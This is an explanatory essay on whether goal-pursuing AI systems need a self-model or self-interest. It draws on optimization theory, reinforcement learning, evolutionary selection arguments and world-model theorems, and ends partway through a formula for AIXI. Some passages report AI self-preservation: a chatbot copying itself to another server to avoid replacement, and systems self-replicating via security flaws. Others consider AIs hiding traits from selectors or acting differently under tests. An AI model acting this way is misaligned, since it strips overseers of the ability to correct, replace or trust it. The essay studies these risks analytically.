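# Whether an optimizing AI system needs a self-model or self-interest

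## What optimization, self-models and self-interest are

In the plainest sense, an AI system pursues a goal when it reliably brings about some outcomes rather than others. A chess program wins games and a route planner finds short routes. This definition leaves open whether such a system must also represent itself, and whether it must care what happens to it. These questions matter to the debate about AI risk because people on both sides tend to assume the answers.

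A common inference is that an AI system is safe because it has no ego. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave the classic statement of this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct and will not try to dominate anyone. The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a current version in *What Does AI Want?* He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which come with a "coherent sense of self" and an impulse toward self-preservation, from the programmed goals of digital systems, which are narrow and come with neither. When a language model seems to deceive someone, he thinks the deception is only apparent, because the model has no "locus of interest", meaning a feedback loop of replication in which the survival of some cohesive agent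 is at stake. Boudry and Friederich (2024) had already argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that whether AI systems acquire selfish traits depends on the kind of selection they undergo.

Some people make the opposite inference, that because a system has goals, it wants to live. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) collects examples. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the Davos conference in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned of its replacement, and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine asked him about this, he argued instead that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people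 gave it. But an agent that needs to survive until its task is done does not want to survive like we do, because most people want to go on living whether or not they have a task to finish.

Both inferences assume that whatever pursues goals has a self it wants to preserve. Alarmed readers conclude that a system with goals must have a will to live, while reassured readers conclude that a system without a self has no goal that could bring it into conflict with people. If the assumption is false, both arguments fail. A system with no ego might still block its own shutdown, and a system that pursues a goal with great skill might let its operators switch it off. Boudry grants that software has goals of a sort and that self-replicating software could do damage much as a virus does, but he still treats the lack of a self and the lack of self-preservation as going together.

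### Optimizers and optimization pressure

An optimizer is a process or system that reliably steers outcomes toward a small set that ranks high by some criterion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on how small the set is. Rank all the possible outcomes, find the fraction *p* that are at least as good as the one the process achieved, and take

$$\text{optimization power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

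Suppose an antenna has a million possible designs and a program finds the best one. Then *p* is one in a million. Each bit of optimization halves *p*, so the program has exerted 19.9 bits, or about 20. If it had found only the thousandth best design, *p* would be one in a thousand and the program would have exerted about 10 bits.

The figure depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains that such measures need both a preference over outcomes and a default distribution, meaning how likely each outcome would be if nobody optimized. The antenna scores many bits against random bends of wire, but loses most of them when the baseline is competent engineers' drafts. Yudkowsky adds that describing something as optimization is justified only if it tells us more than a simpler description would. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a complete description,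 and saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for outcomes, designs or behaviours that score well on a criterion. Machine-learning researchers measure it in several ways, usually while studying Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it in terms of regularization, a restraint that keeps a system from maximizing its score alone. If the restraint has strength α, the pressure is e^(−α), which equals 1 with no restraint and shrinks toward 0 as the restraint grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead measures how far training has moved a model's behaviour from where it began, using a statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

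That distance can be compared with Yudkowsky's bits. The simplest way to optimize a language model's answers is best-of-*N* sampling, which means drawing *N* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), this moves the model at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* from its starting distribution. For a million answers, the limit is 12.8 natural units, or 18.5 bits, close to the 19.9 bits for the antenna. The two measures are not interchangeable, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, improves more slowly per unit of distance than best-of-*N* sampling.

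None of these formulas contains a term that refers to a self. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong optimization pressure on general-purpose AI favours behaviours that keep the system functioning, because a functioning system has more high-scoring courses of action available. This inference doesn't depend on any assumption about how the system regards itself.

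### Convergence, selection and control

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by how a system reaches an outcome, whereas Yudkowsky's measure is based on the outcome itself. For Flint, an optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, even if disturbed along the way. His first example is a few lines of code that compute the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the code is running, the program still arrives at 1.41421356, within limits. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change.

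Billiard balls fail the test because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap also fails because it keeps water in but does nothing to bring back water that has got out. A tree passes because it sprouts a new trunk if it is cut at the base, even though it has no separate part that optimizes the rest.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets Flint's definition. Flint accepts this result, though many readers will find it too broad, and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A system that also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can overcome barriers that gravity alone could not. It is also fragile in a new way, since a small change to the robot's memory could disable the robot or reverse its goal. Flint thinks people who feel that real optimization needs a central mind with intentions are projecting their picture of themselves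 onto the world.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) also divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries many candidates, gets a score for each and keeps the best. Natural selection works like this, and so do the algorithms that train neural networks. A control process gets only one run, like a heat-seeking missile that corrects its course as it flies. A chess program does both, since it searches through many moves before making one that it cannot take back. The distinction matters to whether an optimizer needs to survive, because a selection process can discard almost any candidate and continue, but a missile has to keep working until it reaches its target.

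Demski was answering a paper that reserved "optimizer" for systems that search internally through options and score them against an explicitly represented objective. On that usage, neither a thermostat nor a tree is an optimizer. This narrow meaning is useful for someone worried about deliberate plotting, but here it would settle part of the question by definition, because it makes representation a requirement. Even so, the system would have to represent only the options and the objective, not itself.

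### States, actions, rewards and policies

Much of the theory of goal-directed AI uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, a mathematical model of choice. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard account. At each step the agent is in a state, which contains everything about the past that affects the future, and it takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a reward, a single number. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

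The agent's task is to make the sum of future rewards as large as possible on average. Later rewards usually count for less, by an amount set by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full at the next step, as 0.9 at the step after, and as about 0.39 at the tenth. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The model represents an ending as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives no reward. An agent that receives 1 per step and stops after three steps therefore gets a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

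Sutton and Barto illustrate all this with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is either high battery or low battery. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and on a low battery it can also recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running flat gives a reward of −3 because someone has to rescue the robot. The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols, so the values used here are illustrative. Searching brings two cans on average and waiting brings half a can. A search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search on a low battery runs it flat half the time. With γ at 0.9, the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. From the low state, recharging is worth 12.4, waiting 11.7 and searching 11.3.

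So the robot keeps its battery charged, although nothing in the calculation marks the battery as the robot's own. The textbook defines the agent narrowly, treating whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and joints or a person's muscles and skeleton. Such an agent learns about its body in the same way that it learns about the objects around it.

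### Grades of self-representation

A self-model is information a system has about itself, such as its body, location, policy or goals. Systems can have more or less of it. The square-root program has none, because it stores only a guess about a number and nothing about the computer or the code. The can-collecting robot has a variable that happens to track its own condition, its battery level, but it uses that variable in decisions exactly as it might use the water level in a distant tank.

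The next level up is a third-person model, which describes the system as one object among others. Sutton and Barto also describe a robot arm that receives readings of each joint's angle and speed. If the arm's controller learns how voltages move the joints and uses that knowledge to plan, it has a model of its body, though it need not represent the body as its own.

A system can have an accurate model of itself without knowing that the model describes it. For example, a program might assign jobs to 400 machines in a data centre and itself run on machine 212. Its records show that technicians will switch off machine 212 on Friday, so it moves the jobs elsewhere. All its information about machine 212 is correct, but it lacks self-location, the knowledge of which thing in its world model is itself. Once it has that, it can predict that its own instructions will stop on Friday. Philosophers call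 first-person attitudes of this kind "de se".

The program might also model its own policy and goals, and so predict what it would do in new situations. This does not strictly require self-location, because a program could fully analyse its own source code without identifying it as its own. For language models, researchers use the broader term "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or used.

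### Self-interest, self-preservation and welfare

None of these grades describes what a system cares about. That requires distinguishing a final goal, which a system pursues as an end in itself, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies this distinction to survival in *The Superintelligent Will*. Humans usually place some final value on staying alive. An artificial agent need not, but if it has a goal that concerns the future, it will often have an instrumental reason to continue existing so that it can pursue that goal. Bostrom dislikes calling such reasons "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but we don't say they have a drive to do so.

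A system has self-interest if it has a final goal that concerns itself, such as its own survival or reward. Self-preservation is behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses a system's shutdown, replacement or modification, whatever the cause, so the behaviour alone does not reveal the motive.

In a chess program trained by reinforcement learning, reward is a score that the designers attach to winning, though saying that an agent "maximizes its reward" makes it sound selfish by definition. A system that aims to win and a system that aims for a high reading on its own reward counter could play identically throughout training, but only the second would have self-interest. Nobody can infer the final goal from the reward function, either. The "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" is Maier and colleagues' name for the belief that training produces a model that fully satisfies its training objective.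 They argue that limits on data, model size and computing power make this belief false in practice. The can-collecting robot is a borderline case of self-interest, because its designers penalize it for letting its own battery go flat. With the numbers above, searching on a low battery would be the better choice if they removed that penalty.

Welfare is different from self-interest. A system has a welfare if things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters for its own sake. Boudry says genes have interests because their effects influence how common they become, but nobody worries about hurting a gene. A program whose final goal was to keep its own process running would have self-interest in the sense used here, but whether shutting it down harmed it would still be an open question. An animal in pain has a welfare whether or not it has any goal about its future.

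A system can also have either a self-model or self-interest without the other. Self-interest without a self-model is the harder combination to find, and the best candidate is a living cell. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose work Quanta Magazine describes, regards a cell as a rudimentary agent for which things are good or bad relative to its need to go on existing. The cell senses its internal state, but this is closer to a battery reading than to a model, and the table does not count a single tracking variable as a self-model. Whether the cell's tendency to maintain itself is a "goal" is open to dispute. Di Paolo also imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it uses them and overheats when it does, so that it would put its own existence ahead of its users' tasks.

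| | No self-interest | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| **No self-model** | The square-root program, which corrects a guess and stores nothing about itself | A living cell, on Di Paolo's account, which regulates its membrane to stay in existence |
| **Self-model** | A robot arm that plans with a model of its own joints and aims only at placing objects | A human being; Di Paolo's imagined robot, if it also modelled its own heat and skills |

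## Optimization by processes that represent nothing about themselves

The square-root program optimizes without a self-model, but a sceptic could fairly call it too simple to count. Natural selection, gradient descent and Q-learning are harder to dismiss. Natural selection produced every living species, gradient descent trains nearly all modern AI systems, and Q-learning is a textbook method for learning from reward. Each is still simple enough that we can follow it from start to finish and check it for anything resembling a self.

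### Natural selection

Natural selection occurs when members of a population differ in inherited traits that affect how many offspring they leave. Suppose 10 of 100 bacteria living with a weak dose of antibiotic carry a gene for resistance, and each resistant bacterium leaves two descendants per generation while each of the others leaves one. The next generation then has 20 resistant bacteria out of 110, or 18%. After ten generations the share is over 99%. The population now suits its surroundings only because some bacteria left more copies than others.

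An equation from the population geneticist George Price describes the change in general. If offspring copy their parents exactly, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where *z* is the value of a trait, *w* is the number of descendants an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Set *z* to 1 for a resistant bacterium and 0 for any other. In the first generation the covariance is 0.09 and the average number of descendants is 1.1, so resistance rises by 8.2 percentage points, from 10% to 18.2%. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that the equation doesn't mention genes or biology. It doesn't mention what the individuals represent or want, either.

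Selection of this kind can also produce complex behaviour. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) turned Atari games and robot-control tasks into survival tests for simulated organisms. The organisms had no reward or objective, but those that survived and copied themselves came to solve difficult problems.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent starts with a model that contains adjustable numbers, or parameters, along with some examples and a loss function, which scores how wrong the model's outputs are. At each step the procedure calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

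$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇*L* for the slopes of the loss and η for the step size. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter, currently 1, and should turn 2 into 6. It outputs 2, so its squared error is 16. The slope of that error is −16, and with a step size of 0.05 the parameter rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The model now outputs 3.6 and its squared error is 5.76. After ten steps the parameter is 2.99, close to the correct value of 3.

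The rule doesn't refer to the procedure, the computer that runs it or how long it will run. If an engineer stops the procedure after two steps, the parameter stays at 2.28. The same rule works for a language model with billions of parameters, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text.

A network trained by gradient descent may be quite unlike gradient descent itself. In the discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, his proposal for AI systems with no concept of "me", Steven Byrnes remarks that researchers understand the algorithm that produced the early language model GPT-2 far better than they understand GPT-2. Natural selection has no self-model, yet it produced people, who do. So knowing that a training procedure has no self-model doesn't settle whether the trained network has one.

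### A Q-learning agent

The can-collecting robot from the previous section can learn when to recharge without knowing the chance of running flat. Q-learning gives it a table with one number for each action available in each state. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes that action and then acts as well as it can. Suppose that after some practice the table looks like this:

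| | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High battery** | 10.0 | 8.0 | – |
| **Low battery** | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.8 |

The robot usually takes the action with the highest number in its current row, and occasionally tries another. After each action, the program corrects the number it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

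In this rule, *s* is the state, *a* is the action, *r* is the reward and *s′* is the next state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount rate. In this example, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9.

On a low battery the highest entry is 9.0, so the robot goes searching. This time it runs flat. Someone rescues and recharges it, so its reward is −3 and its next state is high battery, where the best entry is 10.0. The new number is

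$$9.0 + 0.1 \, [-3 + 0.9 \times 10.0 - 9.0] = 8.7$$

Recharging now has the highest number in the row, 8.8, so the robot will normally head for its charger the next time the battery is low.

Only one number in a table changed, though an observer might say the robot has learned to look after itself. The robot's own condition appears in the table only as a row label, and with other labels the same numbers could control a garden's water supply.

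Byrnes classes traditional reinforcement-learning agents as self-aware because their models give a special place to their own actions. That may be fair for an agent that predicts the effects of its actions, but a Q-table contains no model. Although it has a column for each action, the program uses these columns to look up its next output, and they don't describe the agent.

### What follows, and what does not

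Any one of these three processes refutes the claim that every optimizer needs a self-model or a motive. Bacteria become resistant, errors shrink and a robot stops running out of battery, but no step in any of the calculations uses a representation of the optimizer or a wish for it to continue.

We can learn much less from the examples about a flexible agent facing something new. If a second robot starts competing for the charger, the table has no row for that, and the first robot can only revise its five numbers by trial and error. A bacterial population that meets a new antibiotic keeps dying until a resistant variant appears. An agent that must work out what to do before its first mistake needs much more information, and theorems on world models address how much.

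### Does evolution preserve itself?

One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* argues that a process without self-awareness can still pursue self-preservation, and gives evolution as an example. On this view, evolution has filled the planet with more things that evolve, which keeps evolution going. It has also become more efficient, since multicellular organisms have in some sense evolved further and faster than single-celled ones. The commenter adds that "goal" is just our name for this kind of pattern.

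I don't think the pattern amounts to self-preservation for evolution as a whole. Resistance spread because resistant bacteria competed with bacteria that lacked it, but evolution on Earth has never competed with other evolutionary processes that were worse at lasting. Flint's definition of an optimizing system would require evolution to recover reliably when something threatens it, and it doesn't. Selection can favour a variant that overuses its food supply and wipes out the entire population. Also, anyone who asks why evolution has lasted for billions of years is here only because it did. "Evolution preserves itself" mainly describes the outcome.

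The claim that evolution improves itself is better supported. *Evolutionary Connectionism* notes that the products of evolution can alter how evolution works. For example, the way an organism develops affects which variations its descendants can show. It is unclear whether such changes systematically make later adaptation easier, and if they only suit organisms to past environments, they are ordinary evolution. But if lineages that adapt easily tend to replace those that don't, evolution would have a mechanism for getting better at adapting, though one without foresight.

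Byrnes distinguishes optimizers by whether they have foresight. A population of bacteria repeats whatever happened to work, whereas a person can do the right thing the first time because they can predict what will follow. He thinks only foresight about the real world is unusually dangerous. The commenter replies with an imaginary program that fills computer memory with zeros. By chance, it finds a security flaw that opens up more memory, then the network connection, and ends up flooding the internet with requests whose replies are full of zeros.

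The story needs a long run of luck, as the commenter admits, and a real program would probably crash long before it reached the network. But luck matters less when there are many variants and something keeps the ones that last. Another commenter applies this to AI projects. If some happen to have a bias that makes people less likely to shut them down, the projects still running years later will tend to have that bias, even if nobody planned it.

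### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks builds a full argument on this idea. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin and argues that AI development will meet all of them:

- **Variation.** AI systems differ in their goals, their world models and their ability to plan.
- **Retention.** New systems resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models, and even when they train from scratch they reuse architectures, data and training environments.
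- **Differential success.** People copy and adopt some systems more than others.

He expects competition between companies, and between countries, to weaken the safety measures that might otherwise determine which systems spread. A firm whose AI follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose AI follows the rule "don't break the law", so it may win customers. Selection would then favour systems that deceive, gain power and stay in operation.

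One of his examples compares an AI system that is easy to deactivate with one that a company has integrated into its daily operations. Managers are more likely to switch off the first. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 50 systems of each kind. Each year, managers shut down 40% of the easily deactivated systems and 10% of the integrated ones, then replace them with copies of the survivors, in proportion to how many of each kind remain. The integrated share rises to 60% after one year and 88% after five, even if none of the systems knows that it can be shut down.

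This calculation produces persistence, which is not yet self-interest. Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, and says that it requires no selfish intent. His biological example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, extends the term to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. By that standard, a useful research tool could be selfish. Hendrycks also concludes that the most influential AI agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", but his definition doesn't support a claim about motivation without a further argument.

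Biology shows that optimization pressure involving no self-interest can create self-interest. Many animals act to stay alive, and humans value their own survival for its own sake, although the evolution that produced them has no values. Whether the same will happen in AI depends on what people or circumstances select for, and on how the selected systems achieve high scores.

### The reply from domestication

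Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders kept the docile animals and killed or stopped breeding from the aggressive ones. They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what to keep.

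The invented numbers above support them. If the shutdown rates stay the same but managers fill every gap with a system that is easy to switch off, the entangled share falls from 50% to about 30% in five years, even though each entangled system is still harder to remove. The outcome depends on who fills the gaps and what they want.

Eric Drexler, who has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent, observes in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that animals inherit every ability from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Machine learning instead selects parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well they perform tasks. This removes the usual reason to expect a survival instinct, though training may still favour some goals that concern the system itself, such as the pursuit of reward.

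Competition doesn't have to erode safety. Boudry and Friederich note that airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures that helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it is more opaque than an aircraft and has far more uses. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because an army could breed AI systems for lethality just as people have bred fighting dogs.

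A system that understood how people select might hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so explaining the origin of selfishness this way is circular. That seems right about selfishness, but a system could equally hide a goal that had nothing to do with itself.

### How much control breeders have

Domestication is reassuring only as long as people can tell which systems have the traits they want and can keep control of copying. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that people can do this. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that even breeding could go wrong. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological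 Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades without making them any harder to control. This is weak evidence about general-purpose agents. A chess program has no information about its operators and no move that affects them, so getting better at chess could hardly have made it harder to switch off.

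Müller and colleagues also note that anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, so that many people with different aims now do the selecting. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that varied tastes should produce varied systems. That is a good answer for traits that only some users want, but it works less well for a trait that helps a system under almost any selection criterion. Hendrycks's entangled system has such a trait, because it is hard to replace.

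In July 2026 PNAS published a further exchange. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour alone, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but points out that people bred dogs successfully for millennia without understanding genetics. Those dogs, however, could not recognize a test and behave differently during it.

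Both sides expect serious trouble if AI systems start copying themselves, with variations, outside human control. In Tierra, an experiment in which small programs compete for memory and processing time, parasites and deception have evolved even though nobody scores the programs. Imperfect attempts to wipe out such a population could make matters worse by sparing the variants best at evading removal, as antibiotics can spare resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe.

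They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine a step towards it. The system repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry considers this ordinary breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely decide which agents have descendants. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and have copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws, though they acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. A system that can copy itself needs no survival instinct to start a lineage, but selection can produce such an instinct only if the copies vary, pass on their differences and compete.

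*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and open evolution until it is measurable. The paper proposes a risk assessment of the whole system around a model, and thresholds for deciding when it has become evolvable enough to need controls on copying and inheritance.

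## What a capable agent must model, and whether that includes itself

The Q-learning robot had to run flat before it learned to recharge. To act well in situations it has never met, an agent needs information about what its actions will lead to, and several theorems address how much. The oldest comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. People usually quote it as a slogan, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

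### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) treats regulation as keeping outcomes steady. An event in the system and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. In one example, the event is a pheasant flying past at some angle, in some wind and light, and the regulator is the hunter's brain. The paper measures success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy.

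The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule

$$h: S \to R$$

which assigns one of the regulator's actions, *R*, to each event in the system, *S*. The proof is short. Suppose that a hunter facing the same shot sometimes aims ahead of the bird and hits, and sometimes aims straight at it and misses. If hits are already more common than misses, aiming ahead more often would make the outcomes more uniform, so this hunter is not an optimal regulator. An optimal regulator can therefore mix actions in a given situation only if they all lead to the same outcome, and then it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse. That leaves one action per situation.

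"Model" here means only such a rule, which is much less than the slogan suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do just as well without following one, though they call these unnecessarily complex. The rule can also prescribe the same action in every state. A museum roof that stays shut keeps the paintings dry in all weathers, so "stay shut" counts as a model of the weather, even though the roof's position doesn't show whether it is raining. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object to the theorem on these grounds, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes complaints that the theorem's definitions of "model" and "good" are loose. A broken heater that always keeps a room at 40 degrees is a perfect regulator by the entropy measure, because the temperature never varies.

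*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that holds for every good regulator, but it uses a different notion of a model. The agent and its environment each have states, and certain combinations of those states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the pair, started suitably, always stays in a good combination. An observer can then read each of the agent's states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it. If a working thermostat has its heater on only when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, the observer can read "heater on" as the belief that the room is in that range. The theorem guarantees that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses.

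Such a model can still be trivial. A doorstop has one internal state, so the observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases and regard the model as belonging to the observer as much as to the system. Their theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. Even then, the model is of the environment, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a system has a self-model, even if it is very good at keeping itself going.

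### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind make stronger assumptions about the agent and get a more informative result. Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, in which *P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) is the probability of moving to state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. The agent receives goals as instructions. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form chains, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to a charger. They can also offer alternatives, such as cleaning the rooms in either order. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

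The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving a goal is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. With δ at 0.1, it achieves at least 72% of the time what a perfect agent achieves 80% of the time. The theorem says that anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its choices can work out an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

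$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.075. The procedure uses nothing except the agent's policy, so the policy must contain the information.

The estimates come from offering the agent two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a robot calls a lift with a button that works 30% of the time, and it has to try the button ten times. Its first move must be to choose a goal, by turning left for the lift to come at most *r* times or right for it to come more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, "at most 2" has a 38% chance, so a perfect agent turns right. When *r* is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so it turns left. Someone who sees the robot switch between 2 and 3 can infer that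 the button works between about 26% and 36% of the time. More attempts narrow that range, while a higher failure rate on the robot's part makes the switching point less clear.

This argument applies however the agent works inside. Designers can leave out an explicit world model, as in model-free systems, but if the agent becomes this capable, its policy will still contain a world model. The theorem doesn't apply to the can-collecting robot because its table serves a single goal.

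The formula depends heavily on goal depth. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals the same 0.5 probability to within about 0.022 if it can handle goals of depth 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 allow an error nearly five times the probability. A very capable agent may therefore have learned nothing about rare accidents, including those that would wreck it.

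Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. They add that the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

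### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. For example, a robot that has to call the lift at the next step needs to know only which of two buttons is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

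The main theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomizes might turn left 60% of the time and right 40%, so each of its choices carries less information. The proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that always chose between two options with equal probability would have at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices revealed nothing. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.079, compared with 0.053 for an agent that never randomizes. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals, each offering only two alternatives, is enough to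 recover the probabilities from an agent that doesn't randomize.

The result about hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no deadline, so the agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it has made the required attempts. Its only real decision is the first, which requires knowing which alternative is likelier. It can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails for goals about what the agent can observe, since an agent that always sees the same thing can pursue those goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying states. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. For agents that cannot see everything, the theorem therefore covers an odd kind of competence, and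 it is unclear how much an agent would have to model to have a more ordinary kind.

### Where the agent appears in its own world model

These proofs recover *P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*), a table of what follows from each action in each state. The agent enters it only as the input *a*. Similarly, a complete table of what every button on a game controller does contains nothing about the player, including which button the player will press next or why.

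The states may include facts about the agent's body. If the can-collecting robot could pursue many goals, and "low battery" were one of its states, it would have to learn how likely a search is to drain the battery. That is information about the robot itself, but the theorem does not distinguish the battery from the rest of the environment.

The theorem does not cover a robot that someone may switch off for good or that an accident may destroy. It assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, and the proof relies on this because the agent has to keep returning to the same state to repeat an action. A permanent "off" state breaks the assumption, since nothing leads out of it. The theorem can cover a robot that somebody always restarts, and if that robot is capable enough, it must have learned how likely each action is to lead to a period of being off. Capable agents may well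 model permanent shutdown or destruction too, as people model their own deaths, but that does not follow from this theorem.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

A formal model called AIXI takes the idea of an agent with no place in its own world to the limit. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence, an agent that could learn to do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its rule for choosing the action at step *k* as

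$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

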